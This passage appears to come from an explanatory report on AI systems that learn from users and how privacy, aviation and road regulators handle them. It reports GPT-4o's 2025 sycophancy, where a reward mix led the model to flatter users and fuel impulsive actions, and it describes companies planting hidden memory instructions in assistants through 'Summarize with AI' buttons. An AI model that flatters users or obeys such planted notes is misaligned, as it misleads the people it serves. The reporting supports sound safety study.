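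To make the update, called BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues first built a reward model, a program that predicts whether people would call a reply good or bad. They used it to label the conversations, then trained the chatbot on those labels, rather than directly on users' clicks, to produce more replies like the good ones and fewer like the bad ones. A reward model built from about 94,000 user reactions was right 80.7% of the time. One built from about 23,000 paid judgments was right 88.8% of the time, and adding filtered user reactions raised this only to 89.2%. The users helped mainly by supplying realistic conversations, and much less by judging the replies.

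The researchers also found that a chatbot could become less safe as its conversation improved. A small version of the chatbot initially gave safe replies in 64.2% of the most hostile test conversations. After it learned from replies labelled good and bad, its general quality score rose from 83.3% to 90.4%, but its safety score in those conversations fell to 59.8%. Training it specifically to deflect dangerous subjects raised the safety score to 99.6% without lowering the quality score. The experiment gives modest support to the worry that learning to please users can make a chatbot less safe, and shows that a developer who measures the loss can repair it.

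In the final comparison, reviewers rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies as good, compared with 85.3% for the original BlenderBot 3. Meta published those results in June 2023, ten months after the launch. Only Meta could have stopped the public trial before it began, and it chose to keep the trial running. As a result, the chatbot continued to give offensive replies at a low rate for months, mostly when users provoked it.

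### Flattery from satisfied users

A chatbot can behave badly without the influence of trolls, as OpenAI's did in 2025. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were then using each week. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

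OpenAI retrained GPT-4o periodically; the model did not learn during conversations. The retraining used reinforcement learning with several reward signals, and the April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

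An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. The main signal scores a frank answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the signal from users' clicks scores the frank answer at 0.5 and the flattering one at 0.8. If the clicks have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

frank answer: 0.8 − 0.3*w*
flattering answer: 0.6 + 0.2*w*

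Training favours the frank answer until *w*, the weight on pleasing users, reaches 0.4. Two changes that each added 0.25 to *w* would pass when tested alone, but together they would produce a chatbot that flatters users.

OpenAI tested the update before release. The automated test results looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. That trial was poorly suited to detecting flattery because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of signal that had helped cause the problem.

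Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they had no power to block the update. The company had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users were therefore exposed to the problem for up to five days, and it was worst in the first three or four. OpenAI did not report how many people acted on bad advice during that time.

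Cursor could count on programmers to notice broken code, but nothing comparable alerts people when a chatbot flatters them. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to send a furious message to a relative may be delighted with an answer that makes the quarrel worse, and click to approve it. By the time the harm appears, that approval is already in the training data.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Three days later it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let behaviour and personality problems block a release even when the numbers looked good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional early trial for some users and promised to announce even subtle updates. These changes are sensible, and the power to block a release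 matters most because it would have made a difference in April. But OpenAI still decides whether a tester's concern is serious enough to stop a release, without needing anyone outside the company to agree.

### What a rollback can undo

OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o for everyone within about a day because it ran the model on its own servers. Microsoft could likewise shut Tay down completely by taking it offline. Meta gave up some of that control over BlenderBot 3 when it let anyone download the weights of two smaller versions and offered the largest to approved researchers. If someone had found a dangerous fault in a downloaded copy, Meta could have published a correction but could not have made anyone install it, even if a regulator had ordered it to. Even a regulator with full power over a developer may act too late to prevent harm, as South Korea's privacy authority did with the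 chatbot Lee Luda.

Rollback also fails when the bad lesson is stored outside the weights. Microsoft's security researchers found companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one tries to plant a note in the user's AI assistant, telling it to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend the company first. The researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The count covers attempts and does not show how many succeeded. Where one did, going back to an older model would leave the note in place, and the developer would have to find and delete it from the assistant's memory for each affected user.

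A company has to notice a problem before it can undo it. OpenAI needed two days of monitoring to recognise an abrupt change in one of the world's most widely used products. Cursor, at its fastest pace, could have released nine more versions of Composer in that time.

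## Privacy regulators and permission to learn from users

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to the American public without asking any authority for permission. When it wanted to train a later model on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts, it told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) of its plan in March 2024 and did not start until 27 May 2025. The posts were public and Meta already held them, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) delayed the training. The GDPR is the EU's main law on personal data, and it covers any information about an identifiable person.

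The GDPR does not require a licence for most training. A company decides for itself whether its plan is lawful, and must be able to prove that it is. A national authority can investigate, impose a fine or stop the company from using the data. In practice, however, authorities have decided when some systems could learn from people, and on what terms.

### What a company must show

A company needs one of six lawful bases to use personal data. Consent is the best known, but AI developers often rely on "legitimate interests", which does not require them to ask each person first. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, explained how this basis applies to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion guides authorities' decisions and does not approve any particular model. It describes a three-part test for relying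 on legitimate interests.

The company must first identify an interest that is lawful, precisely stated and real. The EDPB accepts that developing a conversational agent to assist users may qualify. A company whose system could learn any job would find it harder to state its interest precisely, because it would not know in advance which jobs its customers wanted the system to do.

The company must then show that it needs the data and has no less intrusive way to reach the same goal. A coding assistant can learn to prefer Python's pathlib module without learning the names of a programmer's clients, so the company should remove those names before training. An authority might also ask why the model's weights need to change at all, when a stored note that someone can delete might be enough.

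Finally, the company must weigh its interest against the interests and rights of the people in the data. Much depends on what those people could reasonably expect, and a line in a privacy policy is not enough to establish that they expected a particular use. For models that adapt to their users, the EDPB suggests asking whether users knew they were supplying personal data for this purpose, and whether the data would change only their own service or everyone's. A nurse who corrects an assistant may expect it to keep applying the correction on that ward, but is less likely to expect the correction to change its answers in other hospitals.

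Even if the company passes this balancing test, people have a right to object for reasons relating to their own situation. The company must then stop processing their data unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. The EDPB lists further safeguards that can help a company pass the test, such as offering an opt-out that needs no reasons and leaving a reasonable period between collecting data and training on it, so that people have time to use their rights.

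The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions. To use it, a company needs a specific exception, such as explicit consent, as well as legitimate interests. The EDPB cites a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on data collected in bulk. Under that ruling, if a company cannot separate sensitive from ordinary items when collecting them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition on processing sensitive data. Nearly every conversation with an AI system working as a doctor would contain such an item.

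### X trained first, and Meta waited

On 7 May 2024, the social media company X began processing Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot Grok. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) said X refused to stop or to delay the next version of Grok, so the regulator asked the Irish High Court for an order, using an urgent power for the first time. On 8 August, X agreed to suspend its use of posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024).

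On 4 September, X gave a permanent undertaking to delete that data and not process it, and the court struck out the case. X denied breaking the law, as The Irish Times reported in *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024), and the court never ruled on whether the training was lawful. The DPC opened an inquiry into that question in April 2025.

Judge Leonie Reynolds had noted in August that X introduced extra protections months after it began processing the posts, and did not give them to all users at once. She also understood that X was already using the data to train Grok, according to remarks published by the Data Protection Commission (2024). X had been processing the posts for 93 days when it agreed to stop. Neither the regulator's statement nor The Irish Times mentions any duty to delete or retrain a model, so Grok may have kept what it had learned.

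Meta's case went differently because Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) raised its concerns before the training began. Meta had originally planned to give people until 26 June 2024 to opt out, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta’s AI training model*. On 14 June, the DPC announced that Meta had paused the plan. Meta returned in April 2025 with a revised plan that covered adults' public posts and people's conversations with its Meta AI assistant, but not private messages between friends.

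Euronews (2025) reported that the changes included updated notices to users and an easier objection form. On 21 May, the DPC acknowledged "significant measures and improvements" and required Meta to report by October on how well they were working. Agence Europe's headline, *DPC approves use of users’ public personal data for Meta AI training* (2025), slightly overstates this, since the regulator decided not to block the training but issued no formal approval.

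A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, filed an urgent application with the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta's training. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before training began. After a provisional examination, it accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective but less intrusive alternative. It also gave weight to users' ability to object or make their posts private.

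The court held that the prohibition would apply to sensitive information about third parties, such as a post mentioning a friend's illness, only once the third party asked Meta to remove it. That makes training on bulk data much easier to defend, but it puts the burden on someone who may not know the post exists. The decision came in summary proceedings, so a court hearing a full case could still disagree.

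The Maltese regulator's *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training* warned users that they had to object before the end of May 2025 to keep their past posts out of the training data. The deadline made sense because removing a post's effects from a trained model is harder than removing the post from a dataset.

### Erasing a person from the weights

The EDPB says that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even when nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of obtaining personal data used in training, whether by attacking the weights or by asking the model questions. Otherwise, the GDPR still applies to the model itself. If authorities find that a company trained a model unlawfully, they can order the company to erase some of the data. If that is impossible, they can order it to erase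 the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate.

Suppose a system updates its weights every night, and on day 200 someone asks the company to erase a conversation from day 20. The company could restore the version saved on day 19, leave out the conversation and repeat about 180 updates. The GDPR normally gives it a month to respond, so it could handle requests in monthly batches. But Cursor's method needs users' reactions to the current version, and the old data only records their reactions to the original versions. Retraining on that data would be expensive and would only approximate the model the company would have had without the conversation.

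Another approach is to limit what the system can learn about anyone in the first place. The EDPB recommends considering differential privacy, a method that adds carefully measured noise during training. Its guarantee compares two training runs, one with a person's data and one without. For any set *S* of possible models,

P(result in *S*, with the data) ≤ e^ε × P(result in *S*, without the data)

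and the same holds with the two runs swapped. A small ε means stronger privacy. If ε is 0.1, including one person's data can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely.

These limits add up when a model keeps learning. Someone whose data enters 365 daily updates, each with an ε of 0.1, has a total ε of 36.5 by the simplest calculation, which guarantees almost nothing. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but the protection still weakens with regular use. A bystander mentioned on only one day would keep the 0.1 guarantee. The limits also mean that a single user's correction would have very little effect on the model, so a system designed to learn quickly from a few examples would lose much of its advantage.

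### Penalties in South Korea and Italy

In December 2020, the South Korean company Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the personality of a 20-year-old student. It had trained the chatbot on about 9.4 billion messages from roughly 600,000 people who had uploaded their chats to the company's other apps, including one that analysed couples' messages for signs of affection. The chats included messages from partners, who had not necessarily signed up for the apps. Lee Luda made abusive remarks about minorities and sometimes produced what looked like real people's personal details, and Scatter Lab withdrew it after about three weeks.

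South Korea's privacy authority fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, about $92,000, in April 2021. The company had told its users that it might use their data to develop new services. The authority decided that people who signed up to have their relationships analysed could not have expected this to include a chatbot. A regulator asking the EDPB's question about reasonable expectations would probably have reached the same decision. The fine was small and came more than three months after the chatbot, Lee Luda, went offline. Scatter Lab released a rebuilt version in 2022.

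At the end of March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy. ChatGPT returned on 28 April with a fuller privacy notice, a form for objecting to training and a question about users' age. In December 2024, the Garante announced a €15 million fine, partly because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate lawful basis. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

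In February 2023, the Garante also stopped Replika, a companion chatbot made by the American company Luka, from using Italians' data, out of concern for children and emotionally vulnerable people. In April 2025, it fined Luka €5 million for failings that included having no lawful basis for using the data and no effective age checks. It also opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained the underlying model.

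A company that wants to release a learning system may treat a fine years later as a business expense. An order to stop using data is more serious, because the system cannot serve people without processing what they type.

### When every conversation is a lesson

A user might tell an assistant about a sister's depression and ask how to help, and the assistant might learn from the exchange immediately. The user could have turned learning off before starting, and a clear switch for doing so would do much to respect the user's own right to object. But the sister cannot turn learning off and does not know about the conversation, even though it includes information about her health.

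Meta's users had about six weeks between the announcement and the start of training, but in the sister's case there is no gap. The EDPB presents such a gap as a useful safeguard, not a fixed requirement, so its absence would not automatically make the learning unlawful. The company would need other protections instead, and most of those available work poorly here. Software can replace names before training, but "my sister, who teaches music in our village" may identify her just as well. The Cologne court's reasoning would also give the company little support, because it relied on people being able to ask for removal, and the sister has never heard of the training, so she cannot object to it.

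The company could keep the conversation in the user's own deletable memory and wait, say, 30 days before using a filtered version to change the weights. The delay would give the user time to reconsider and the company time to look for sensitive material. The result would again be close to periodic retraining, and the sister would still not know. A European authority might well accept this arrangement for office work. It would be much harder to defend for medicine or counselling, where the work routinely involves other people's secrets.

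As of December 2026, the existing GDPR still applies, but EU legislators may change the rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting companies rely explicitly on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The member states' draft of May 2026 removed this clause, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), but the position they agreed on 21 October includes a version of it, Article 88 bis. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, as Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and negotiations can start only after that.

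The member states' text could help a system that learns in use, because it covers the operation of AI as well as its development, but how much it would help is disputed. The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), argues that companies' interests would generally prevail over people's rights, including those of people who had never been customers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reads the text more narrowly and expects the balancing test to survive, because it is part of the legal basis that the new article refers to. Under either reading, people would keep the right to object.

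The text would also allow for sensitive data that ends up in training material incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the system's answers and away from third parties. An output filter might then be enough for the sister's depression, if the user mentioned it while asking for help with a work schedule, but it would not obviously be enough for an AI doctor, which collects health information on purpose.

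### A lawful lesson can still be dangerous

None of these authorities tested whether the system was safe after it had learned. The Korean fine concerned Scatter Lab's use of personal data, although much of the public anger was about Lee Luda's abusive remarks about minorities. Valid consent for every thumbs-up click OpenAI used in April 2025 would not have made ChatGPT flatter its users any less. A developer could even train a model to write attack software using only invented examples, which would leave a privacy authority no personal data to examine.

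The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) asks data protection authorities to consider some wider harms, including risks to people's physical and mental integrity, when they weigh a company's interests. This gives authorities a reason to ask about safety, but no test suite or maximum failure rate to apply. The EDPB also notes that the authorities' decisions do not replace those made under the AI Act or other laws.

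Privacy authorities can also act on a released system's output if it involves personal data. In February 2026, the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry into sexualised images of real people, including children, that were already on X and that users had apparently made with Grok.

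## Aviation, where regulators exclude learning in flight

Unlike privacy authorities, aviation authorities must decide whether a system is safe before it carries passengers. They have approved software for decades, but neither the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) nor the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has an accepted way to approve a safety-related system that keeps learning in flight.

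### How aircraft software gets approved

Suppose an airliner must stay controllable after one engine fails. Engineers turn that requirement into a more detailed one for the rudder, then into requirements for the rudder's software, and finally into code. They link each piece of code to the requirement it serves, and each requirement to tests. They also label every version so that an inspector can confirm the aircraft has the software they tested. If they change the software later, they must work out which evidence to replace.

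The amount of evidence depends on the worst thing a failure could do. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets these levels:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives the developer must meet |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

Regulators ask how engineers built the software because testing alone cannot show that it is safe enough. For large airliners, the usual target is for a catastrophic failure to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

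A neural network breaks part of this chain even when it is frozen. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that engineers cannot match individual weights to requirements. A standard check that tests have exercised all the code also becomes useless, because a single input can exercise the whole network. The three work for the aircraft and equipment makers Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, which want regulators to agree on a replacement for this evidence.

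Collins has already reached one such agreement with the FAA, for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company chose a level D function, and the pilot always makes the decision. It gave the FAA details of the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the two agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

If the network also learned from whether pilots accepted its recommendations, as Cursor's Tab does with programmers, each aircraft would have a different network after a month. The agreement would cover none of them, even though the worst likely result would still be a poor suggestion.

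### What the two agencies have said

EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0*, published in May 2023, calls learning during operation "incompatible with current certification processes". Allowing it would require large changes to the rules, and the agency wants to strongly limit it in safety-related systems. EASA's March 2024 guidance covers models frozen at approval and excludes online learning, aviation's term for continual learning. Even for frozen models, the agency said it would at first refuse machine learning at levels A and B. If a model had learned from unlabelled data, the agency would accept it only at level D.

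EASA began turning this guidance into rules in November 2025 with a proposal called NPA 2025-07. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal's summary includes no route for online learning. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to specific areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

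In June 2026, EASA (2026) published draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no person present. A developer can do all the reinforcement learning in a simulator and freeze the result before approval, so this addition does not necessarily allow learning in flight. The unsigned essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026) reports that the draft covers only AI built for specific jobs, and quotes EASA as saying that artificial general intelligence "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". If so, Sutskever's system would face a second obstacle in European aviation, even with its weights frozen.

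The FAA's July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A company may periodically retrain a learned system on data from flights, but it must show that each new version is safe before releasing it. The time this takes limits how often the company can update the system. Driverless-car companies also release versions that stay fixed in use.

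The FAA accepts that nobody can qualify each version of a learning AI, so the evidence would have to cover the learning process. It suggests this may require new regulations, for example on constant monitoring or repeated certification. But it gave the work a lower priority and expected it to stay at an early research stage for more than three years, until after mid-2027. The FAA's position is not a legal ban, but an applicant would have no accepted method to follow and would have to persuade the agency to develop one.

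American and European industry bodies are also writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, SAE ARP6983 in the United States and EUROCAE ED-324 in Europe. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that the first edition was due in mid-2026 and would cover only levels C and D, because the working group had not agreed on initial guidance for levels A and B. EASA (2026) did not mention the standard in its September summary of recent developments for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, but the summary mainly covered EASA's own work.

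Publishing the planned standard would not create a way to approve online learning. Under the standard, engineers train a model, verify it, and then check that the version installed on the aircraft still performs as the trained one did. A system that learned in flight would need that check again after every update.

The two agencies also disagree about which evidence matters most. The FAA worries that the standard focuses mostly on how engineers develop a model and too little on testing the finished one. EASA puts more weight on the learning process, but its approach depends on people selecting and checking the training data, which nobody can do for data a system learns from during a flight.

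### The neural network that adapted on an F-15

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project tested a neural network that learned in flight to help pilots keep control of an aircraft after damage or a system failure. NASA used a heavily modified two-seat F-15 fighter with canards, small extra control surfaces ahead of the wings.

In the project's second phase, flown in the mid-2000s, a fixed part of the software calculated how the aircraft should respond to the pilot's stick. If the pilot asked only for the nose to rise and the aircraft also rolled, the network used the difference to adjust its weights. It then added a correction to the commands for pitch, roll or yaw, but never flew the aircraft alone.

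NASA limited these corrections to a range of permitted values that could shift only slowly. If the network produced a correction outside the range, the software cut it back to the nearest limit. If the network's corrections stayed outside the range for too long, the software switched off the experimental system and returned the aircraft to its conventional controls. The pilot could also switch off the experimental system at any time.

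The project simulated two main kinds of failure. In one, the software held one of the horizontal tail surfaces still, so a command to pitch also made the aircraft roll. In the other, it changed how the canards moved, which made the aircraft less stable in pitch. Switching off the experimental system also removed the simulated failure.

NASA engineers reported in 2007 that pilots had tested the locked tail surface while flying in formation, which requires small, precise corrections. With the network learning, the aircraft generally responded better in pitch, but in roll the pilot and the aircraft tended to fall into a cycle of overcorrection.

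In the tests with reduced stability, reported in 2008, the network made the aircraft more stable and brought its response closer to the intended one. But the network's weights kept changing as the aircraft manoeuvred, so a test result could go out of date during a single flight.

NASA could make these flights without an FAA certificate because it reviews the safety of its own research aircraft. The conditions also kept the risk low. The crew had ejection seats and knew they were testing an experimental system. They flew planned manoeuvres over a test range, with enough height to recover, while engineers on the ground watched the data. The FAA likewise accepts more risk in experimental flights than in scheduled passenger service, and it recommends experimental flights for gaining experience with AI.

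Airline passengers have not agreed to take part in an experiment and have no ejection seats. An airline also flies in all kinds of weather, with hundreds of pilots who learn from manuals and simulators how the automation behaves and fails. If every aircraft learned from its own flights, a pilot who changed aircraft during the day might find that the same controls behaved differently.

### The case for adapting to damage

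Excluding learning could also lead to deaths, because a fixed controller may fail when damage changes how an aircraft flies. In 1989, an engine on United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart and destroyed all the hydraulic systems that moved the control surfaces. The pilots steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing. A system that could work out within seconds which controls still had an effect might do better.

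But engineers later solved this emergency without a system that learns. In the 1990s, NASA landed an F-15 and an MD-11 airliner with software that steered using engine thrust alone, following rules engineers had designed in advance. Learning therefore helps most clearly with damage nobody has anticipated, which is also the hardest kind to test.

Adaptation can also cause accidents. In 1967, a rocket-powered X-15 broke up during descent, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Its controller, far simpler than a neural network, adjusted how strongly it responded to the aircraft's movements. An oscillation kept that response too strong, and Adams could not recover.

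To do more good than harm, an adaptive controller must cause fewer crashes in ordinary flight than it prevents after severe damage. As a rough example, suppose damage that would otherwise cause a crash occurs once in 100 million flight hours, and the controller saves half of those aircraft. It would save five aircraft per billion hours, so its own mistakes would have to cause fewer than five crashes per billion hours. No practical amount of test flying could show that the rate is that low.

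A designer could improve the odds by keeping the learning off until sensors detected damage. Mistakes in learning could then affect an undamaged aircraft only after a false alarm. This seems the most defensible form of learning in flight because, false alarms aside, it would operate only when damage had already made the approved controller less reliable.

EASA may start giving some credit for lives saved. According to mefby, the June draft would let an applicant meet requirements one level lower if a system made flying safer overall, but not if its failure could be catastrophic. That exception would usually cover flight controls, so the proposal would do little for a system like NASA's.

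### A simple controller that can take over

Another way to make learning acceptable is to stop relying on the learning system for safety. The system flies the aircraft while a frozen monitor tracks measurements such as speed, height and bank angle. If the aircraft approaches a limit, the monitor hands control to a simple frozen controller that can, for example, level the wings and climb. Engineers call this design runtime assurance. Regulators would approve the monitor and the backup controller, and would need to know much less about what the learning system had learned.

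Suppose the learner would cause a crash *L* times per flight hour if nothing stopped it. The monitor misses the danger or reacts too late with probability *m*, and the backup fails to recover with probability *b*. If both probabilities are small, the crash rate is about

*L* × (*m* + *b*)

If the learner would cause a crash once in 1,000 hours, *m* and *b* together must be no more than one in a million to reach the target of one in a billion. About three million trials without a failure could support that figure, and it might be feasible to run them in a simulator. Because the monitor and backup never change, the results would remain valid when the learner updated its weights.

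However, the trials must resemble the dangers the learner will create, and those dangers can change as it learns. It might approach the limits faster, or in combinations the testers never tried. Its own error rate, *L*, could also rise. Regulators would still need some control over the learner, such as NASA's limits on how large its corrections could be and how fast they could change.

The FAA plans to study runtime assurance for learned AI. It asks why a company would not use the backup all the time if the backup can guarantee safety. One reason may be that the backup is safe but not very useful. For example, a controller that levels the wings and climbs can prevent a crash, but it cannot complete the journey efficiently. The FAA also asks whether the engineers designed the monitor correctly and how confident anyone can be in the backup.

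Simplicity doesn't settle those questions. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people after a fairly simple automatic function, acting on false readings from a single sensor, repeatedly pushed their noses down. A takeover controller would have similar power over the aircraft, although the 737 MAX function was not a backup for a learning system. Taking over on a false alarm could be as dangerous as failing to take over when needed.

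Damage is an even harder problem for this design. Engineers would normally prove that the backup works on a healthy aircraft, but a pilot would most need the learning system after the aircraft had lost part of a wing or tail. The backup might then be unable to fly the aircraft. NASA avoided this difficulty because switching off its experimental system also removed the simulated damage, leaving a healthy F-15.

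A simple takeover controller could therefore answer much of the regulators' objection to a system that learns to save fuel or fly more smoothly on a healthy aircraft. It would be much less convincing for a system that learns to control a damaged aircraft, unless engineers had also tested the takeover controller with many kinds of damage.

It would be weaker still for Sutskever's trainee doctor. A simple monitor could catch an excessive dose but, like any frozen filter, would have difficulty detecting a wrong diagnosis. Medicine also has no safe fallback equivalent to levelling the wings, because stopping treatment can harm the patient too.

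## Road vehicles that learn as a fleet but drive with frozen software

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, collects recordings from its cars, uses them to train a new version of its driving software, and sends that version to the fleet. Tesla does much the same with the driver-assistance software in its customers' cars. Between updates, the model in each car is frozen, so it doesn't learn while driving. This periodic retraining gives road regulators a fixed version to examine.

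### How a fleet learns

Suppose a robotaxi drives into a freeway lane that workers have closed with an unusual pattern of cones. The car saves its sensor recordings from the seconds before and after. Staff search the fleet's other recordings for similar scenes, label where the car should have gone, and add the examples to the training data. Engineers train a new version of the driving model and replay the recordings to check that it stays out of the closure. They also run it through thousands of other scenes, because a model that has learned to avoid cones may brake hard for a single cone at the roadside. Test drivers try it on a closed course and on public roads. The company then sends it to a few cars, and later to the rest.

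A recording can't show how other road users would have responded to different driving. If the new version brakes earlier than the old one did, the van behind it in the recording will not slow down, so the simulator has to generate the van's response. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, warns that simulations carry the biases of their models and data. It also warns that manufacturers may tune their software to a known set of test scenes, and recommends that authorities keep updating and randomising the scenes.

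Because the cars in a fleet run the same software, they share its faults as well as what it has learned. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and both cars wrongly predicted how it would move. Two human drivers might have made different mistakes. Waymo corrected the fleet's software and filed a recall. Such a fleet is close to the merged learner that Patel described to Sutskever, with the important difference that engineers test each merger before any car uses it.

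### Approval attaches to a version

Governments negotiate vehicle rules in a forum hosted by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). One of these rules, Regulation 156, covers software updates and applies in the EU, Japan and many other countries, but not in the United States. A manufacturer must hold a certificate, valid for up to three years, showing that it can manage updates safely and keep track of the software in its vehicles. Before each update, it must work out whether the change affects anything an authority has approved. A new steering model does, unlike a new map colour, so the manufacturer must go back to the authority before sending it to customers.

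Industry accepted early on that this should apply to AI. In the minutes in UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the carmakers' representative supported the view that a new version of AI software relevant to approval needs approval before deployment. An expert from the International Telecommunication Union added that developers would have to freeze and test the software first. Under this approach, a car that changed its steering model every night would need a new approval each time. The minutes are not law, but they show how little support there was for cars that learn on the road.

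The UN forum adopted a broader set of rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. One part, Regulation 185, will let countries recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of the notice. The other part is a Global Technical Regulation, and each country must decide whether to write it into its own law.

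Under these rules, a system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It must also describe the roads, speeds and weather the system can handle, run an audited safety management system, and monitor its cars after release. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that the rules rely more on these duties than on pass-or-fail tests, an approach that should suit software that changes often. However, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a detailed summary by the American law firm Sidley, describes no route to approval for a car whose model weights change as it drives.

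Governments are discussing whether every new version needs its own approval. In October 2026, the Netherlands presented a plan under which authorities would check how a company manages its AI, including its data, testing and control of changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, one aim is to avoid re-approving model updates. Skipping re-approval would shorten the wait between finding a fault and correcting it on the road, but the authority would depend on the company's judgement that an update was safe. The plan still assumes that the company tests a finished version before releasing it.

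Even with frozen software, an update can undermine the certificate for an unchanged part. ITF gives the example of automatic brakes, which may behave differently than they did at certification once the hazard-detection software has changed.

### Who gives permission

| Place | Who decides before release | What happens when the software changes | How permission can shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | A national authority tests and approves the vehicle type | The authority must approve changes that affect its approval | Authorities can restrict or withdraw approval and order recalls |
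| United States, federal | The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets federal standards | The manufacturer can usually release the update without asking | The federal regulator can investigate and order a recall |
| California | The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants permits for testing and deployment | The company can usually update, but needs agreement to add new kinds of road or new areas | The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke a permit |
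| Britain, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The transport secretary authorises the vehicle and a company that answers for it | The company must keep the vehicle safe and lawful | The transport secretary can change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation |

The American federal system is the most open to frequent updates. No federal rule yet sets out how well an automated system must drive, and Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, is preparing voluntary guidance and will take comments until at least July 2027. The guidance may cover driving through road works, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

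Britain's Act may fit a changing product best, because a named company stays responsible for how the vehicle drives after authorisation. The company therefore cannot defend a bad update by saying an earlier version passed. The vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it, and the Act bases its safety standard on careful and competent human drivers. But the government has been aiming to bring the full scheme into force only in the second half of 2027, so there is little experience to judge it by.

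### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), now called Tesla Assisted Driving, steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, gave the system its first European approval in April 2026. Drivers in the Netherlands may now take their hands off the wheel as long as they stay attentive.

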